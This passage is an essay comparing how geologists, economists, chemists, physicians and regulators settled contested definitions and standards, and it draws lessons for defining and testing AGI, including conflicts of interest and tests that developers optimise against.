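In the middle row, the second test is a little harder but ranks the systems in the same order with similar gaps. In the bottom row, it reverses A's position relative to the other two, so at least one of the tests is not measuring what both teams say it does. A trial like this would cost little compared with training a model and would show how much a score depends on who wrote the questions.

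### An epoch that geologists turned down

The Anthropocene is a proposed epoch in which human activity dominates the Earth's surface. A working group wanted to add it to the official geological time scale, with a start date in the early 1950s, when fallout from nuclear tests began to settle around the world. A new epoch needs a physical marker in rock or sediment, and the group chose the top 10 to 15 centimetres of mud from Crawford Lake in Canada.

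The decision passed through several bodies, starting with the 18 voting members of a subcommission on recent geological periods. Approval required 60%. The Institut Botànic de Barcelona (2024) reports that 12 voted against, four voted in favour, and two abstained. Critics of the proposal had argued that people began to change the planet long before the 1950s, and at different times in different places, which does not fit an epoch with a single starting date.

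The subcommission's chair and a vice-chair protested. In a statement reproduced by Clifford (2024), they called the vote "alleged" and objected that someone had given unverified information to the press. The working group complained of procedural irregularities and missing scientific counter-arguments, according to the University of Vienna's *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision*. But the higher bodies upheld the result, and Eos reports that the International Union of Geological Sciences declared the vote valid after a heated discussion.

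When the IUGS (2024) announced that the Anthropocene had been rejected as a formal epoch, it predicted that scientists, politicians and the public would go on using the word, and called it "an invaluable descriptor of human impact on the Earth system". The geologists had decided only whether to change their time scale. The present epoch remained the Holocene, which began 11,700 years ago.

If an official body ruled that no system qualified as AGI, companies and journalists would probably still use the term, just as people still say "Anthropocene". The ruling would matter only where people had agreed to follow it, such as in a contract or a law. If people failed to agree on a definition of AGI, they would also have no older official one to fall back on, whereas the geologists could keep the Holocene.

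### Recessions, dated afterwards

In the United States, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) committee of about eight economists decides when a recession began and ended. NBER is a private organisation, and its president appoints the committee's members. They define a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, they look at several monthly figures, including incomes, employment, spending and industrial production, and have no fixed rule for weighting them.

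A decline counts as a recession only if it is deep, widespread and long to some degree, but an extreme result on one criterion can partly make up for a weak result on another. Although the 2020 recession lasted only two months, the committee counted it because the fall was so deep and widespread. The economists use judgement to decide how far one criterion can make up for another, which Fourati tried to do for AGI scores with a formula.

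Journalists often use a simpler rule, which defines a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling output. The committee rejects this rule because output is only one of several measures and a very small fall might not matter. In the summer of 2022, official figures showed that output had fallen for two quarters, and politicians argued about whether the country was in recession. The committee never declared one. In 2024 government statisticians revised the second quarter's figure to slight growth, so the period no longer met the two-quarter rule either.

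The committee avoids such embarrassments by waiting, an approach that NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* calls "retrospective". The committee has announced turning points between four and 21 months after they occurred, and it has not changed a date since its creation in 1978. A central bank can't wait that long to cut interest rates, so it acts on monthly data and forecasts. Governments could likewise respond to particular AI abilities as soon as tests reveal them, and leave historians or a committee to say later when AGI arrived.

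### What the lasting decisions had in common

The table compares the five cases with AGI on the features that seem to have helped.

| Case | Who has authority | Published criteria | Independent checks | Use that needs one answer | How people revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | IAU | Yes, with no figure for "cleared" | Any observatory can study the same bodies | Naming and listing bodies | Another vote |
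| New element | Two scientific unions | Yes, in detail | Outside experts, referees and rival laboratories | Credit and a name | The unions update the criteria |
| Temperature | Nobody at first, later an international system of units | They developed with the instruments | Different instruments compared | Combining results from many laboratories | Better instruments and theory |
| Anthropocene | Geologists' commission and union | Yes | Higher bodies reviewed the vote | One time scale for maps and research | A new proposal |
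| Recession | NBER's committee, by custom | Yes, with no fixed weights | Anyone can examine the public data | One chronology for research | The committee can change a date |
| AGI | Nobody | Several rival sets | Some outside tests, mostly of released models | Depends on the purpose | Each author alone |

These five cases show that a definition can work without some of these features, although five cases, all of them famous, are too few to prove which features are necessary. Temperature became measurable before any official body had authority over it, because the instruments increasingly agreed. The recession committee has no exact formula, but economists trust it and can check its data. Where a definition was weak in one respect, it was strong in another. Definitions of AGI are weak in several respects at once, which makes it harder for a strength in one to make up for a weakness in another.

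The most easily overlooked feature of these cases may be that some use of the term requires a single answer. Two official names for an element would confuse chemists, and two geological time scales would make maps hard to compare. The definition of a planet matters most to people who name and list astronomical bodies, and they have largely accepted it. Some of the scientists who study Pluto's surface don't need a single definition and do without the official one.

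AGI does not need the same definition for every use, so a body that wanted its definition to last could start with a single use, such as deciding when companies may advertise a product as AGI.

### Authority, and definers with something to sell

Nobody today has accepted authority over the term AGI, and people who think AI cannot follow these examples cite this as a reason. But NBER had no accepted authority either when it published its first business-cycle dates in 1929. The Department of Commerce began printing them only in 1961, without endorsing them, and the government has never produced a rival list. Economists came to rely on NBER because its researchers had spent decades studying the subject. The criteria for new elements also met resistance from the laboratories whose claims they were meant to settle.

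The planet vote also shows that authority can survive public protest. A body for AGI would need to persuade only the people who would use its verdicts. Its lack of authority is therefore a difference of degree from other sciences. The difference is still serious, because NBER had more than thirty years to earn its position, while a test of AI can become outdated in months.

The companies that most often define AGI also build and sell AI systems. Psychiatry has faced a similar conflict of interest. The American Psychiatric Association writes the diagnostic manual that American doctors, courts and researchers use, and earns money by selling it. Lisa Cosgrove and colleagues found in 2006 that 95 of the 170 experts who worked on the manual's fourth edition had financial ties to drug companies. Every member of the panels on mood disorders and on schizophrenia had such ties. A broader definition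 of depression can bring drug companies more customers for antidepressants, just as a looser definition of AGI can help an AI company claim success.

For the fifth edition, published in 2013, the association made its experts disclose their ties to drug companies and limited what they could earn from those companies while they worked on it. Critics found that about 69% of the group in charge still had ties to the industry. The manual has kept its place largely because so many people need a common set of diagnoses, even though its categories are not especially reliable. In trials of the new criteria, pairs of clinicians who separately interviewed the same patients agreed only modestly on major depression, scoring 0.28 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. So a definition can last despite a conflict of interest, but the conflict gives people a reason to distrust it,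 and psychiatrists have never fully overcome that distrust.

Chemists and physicists found a better arrangement, in which people from laboratories that search for new elements can help write the criteria but cannot judge their own institution's claims. When the unions revised the criteria in 2017, five of the six people they appointed worked at laboratories that had taken part in the search. Nobody else knew as much about the experiments. AI companies could likewise help write criteria, provided that they had no vote on whether their own systems met them.

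Such a rule would work only if the judges could see the evidence. The experts on new elements have a right to ask for the original data, and rival laboratories can try to repeat the experiment. An AI company can keep a model private, and few organisations could afford to train another like it. This too is a difference of degree, because the search for new elements also has just a few main competitors, which The Oxford Scientist's *Beyond oganesson* attributes to political tensions. In 2017 the US State Department refused to let an American laboratory renew its long-standing agreement with Dubna.

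### People as the yardstick

A definition that compares machines with people depends on a standard that varies. Early thermometry had this problem when one reference point was the hottest water a hand could bear, because some people can bear more heat than others. Physicists solved it by using steam as the reference point instead. AI researchers can't make a similar substitution for "human-level", because the term itself is a comparison with people.

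Medicine shows that a standard can work even when the people it is based on vary. In 1994 experts at the World Health Organization defined osteoporosis in women as bone density at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young adult women. Young women's bone density varies, but doctors use a fixed reference sample and include that variation in the scale. If the average is 1.00 and the standard deviation is 0.12, the threshold is 1.00 − 2.5 × 0.12, or 0.70. The choice of 2.5 is partly a convention, but doctors can defend it by pointing to the rate of fractures below the threshold.

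People can also serve as the measuring instrument. Chang and Barwich (2015) argue in *Sensory Measurements* that tests of the sense of smell deserve to be called measurements and face the same problems of standardisation as physical measurements. So using people as the standard does not make AI fundamentally different from other sciences. A definition of AGI can use a sample of people from a stated date, as Burnell and colleagues propose. But such a definition still lacks an equivalent of the fracture rate, some evidence that important consequences become more likely once a system passes the threshold.

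### When law and money depend on the word

Unlike the decision that Pluto is not a planet, a definition of AGI could affect employment law, safety rules and the value of companies. These interests may not overwhelm an attempt at a scientific definition. The definition of death had even greater consequences, since it could decide whether a surgeon who removed a heart had committed homicide.

Before the 1950s, when a person stopped breathing, their heart soon stopped too. Ventilators changed this by keeping the heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating such patients as dead. It openly gave two practical reasons: patients with no hope of recovery were a burden on their families and on hospitals that needed the beds, and an obsolete definition of death could cause controversy over organs for transplants.

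American lawyers and doctors then divided the work. Under a model law of 1981, a person is dead after irreversible loss of either heartbeat and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. The law leaves the choice of tests to "accepted medical standards", so doctors can improve the tests without a change in the law. Every state has adopted the model law or something similar. Separate rules on organ donation keep the doctor who declares a death from taking part in the transplant, much as the unions keep members of a claimant's laboratory from judging its claim.

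The arrangement has not ended all disagreement. In December 2013, doctors in California declared thirteen-year-old Jahi McMath dead by the brain criterion. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law allows a religious exemption, and machines supported her body there until 2018. For more than four years, she was legally dead in California but not in New Jersey. An attempt to update the model law stopped in 2023 because its drafters could not agree.

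A word can therefore have huge legal consequences and still get a workable definition, so this is another difference of degree. But practical motives were not enough. Doctors also had evidence that patients who met the criteria, after careful testing, did not recover. A legislature that used the term AGI in a law could divide the work the same way, by stating the ability that concerned it and letting an outside body choose the tests. It would have more trouble finding comparable evidence, because nobody yet knows what reliably follows when a system reaches a given score.

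### A goal, or something found in nature

AGI is something engineers are trying to build, whereas stars and rocks existed before anyone classified them. But AI shares this feature with research on heavy elements. Laboratories are competing to make element 119, which, as far as anyone knows, does not exist anywhere. Hofmann and colleagues accept that "discovery" here means producing an element and then identifying it.

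Element 119 is different because everyone knows that success means producing an atom with 119 protons. Physicists may struggle to detect one, but they won't disagree about what counts. AGI researchers currently have no comparable criterion, though they might one day find one if Wang is right that intelligence is a single principle.

Philosophers of science describe some concepts, such as poverty, as covering too many different things for a single scale to capture without losing part of their meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that researchers then have to use several indicators, or different measures for different purposes. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* similarly argues that scientists could standardise the meaning of temperature but can't do the same for quality of life, because what makes a life good differs too much between people.

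If general intelligence is like poverty, better measurement will produce a more accurate cognitive profile but never a single number that everybody should accept. AGI would then be the same kind of concept as poverty or a recession, and a different kind from temperature or a new element. Economists date recessions without assuming that they have a natural boundary. Nobody knows yet whether general intelligence is more like temperature or poverty. Regnault's approach offers a way to find out, because tests of a single underlying ability should increasingly agree as researchers improve them. If carefully made tests of general ability kept ranking systems in different orders, that would be good evidence that general intelligence is like poverty.

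### Tests that wear out

Measuring standards wear out too. A metal bar defined the metre until 1960, when physicists replaced it with a more stable standard. They could show that the new standard agreed with the old one as closely as anyone could measure the bar, so surveyors did not have to remeasure their countries.

AI tests lose their value for a different reason, which is that developers train their systems to do well on them. In all five cases from other sciences, the definition had little or no effect on the thing being measured. Publishing a standard for thermometers does not change the temperature at which water boils, and agreement among physicists on what to look for does not change how a nucleus decays. Even an economy does not grow or contract in order to influence a committee. AI differs in kind because its systems are products, and their makers have every reason to change them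 in response to the test. Fixed criteria for AGI will therefore tend to lose their value even if everybody accepts them.

It isn't unique to AI, however. Teachers prepare pupils for particular exams, and car makers design engines to pass emissions tests. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected when they were being tested and cut emissions only during the test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The limit was clear and the laboratory test was repeatable, but the test failed because the manufacturer knew what it would involve.

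European regulators now also test cars on ordinary roads, where traffic, weather and hills vary. They kept a numerical limit but made it harder to build a car that was clean only in the laboratory. AI testers could similarly keep the required ability fixed while changing the tasks, which they could take from real work that nobody had prepared for a test. They would have to run both the old and new tasks on the same systems, as the physicists did with the metre, to show that the standard had not changed. That would make it easier to judge accusations of moving the goalposts.

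Assessing real work takes longer than grading a quiz. If the required ability is running a project for six months, a tester can't honestly give a verdict the week a model launches. The recession committee accepts delays of this length because it would rather be late than have to correct itself. A company that wants to announce AGI on the day it releases a model has an incentive to rush the verdict, which is a good reason to let someone else decide.
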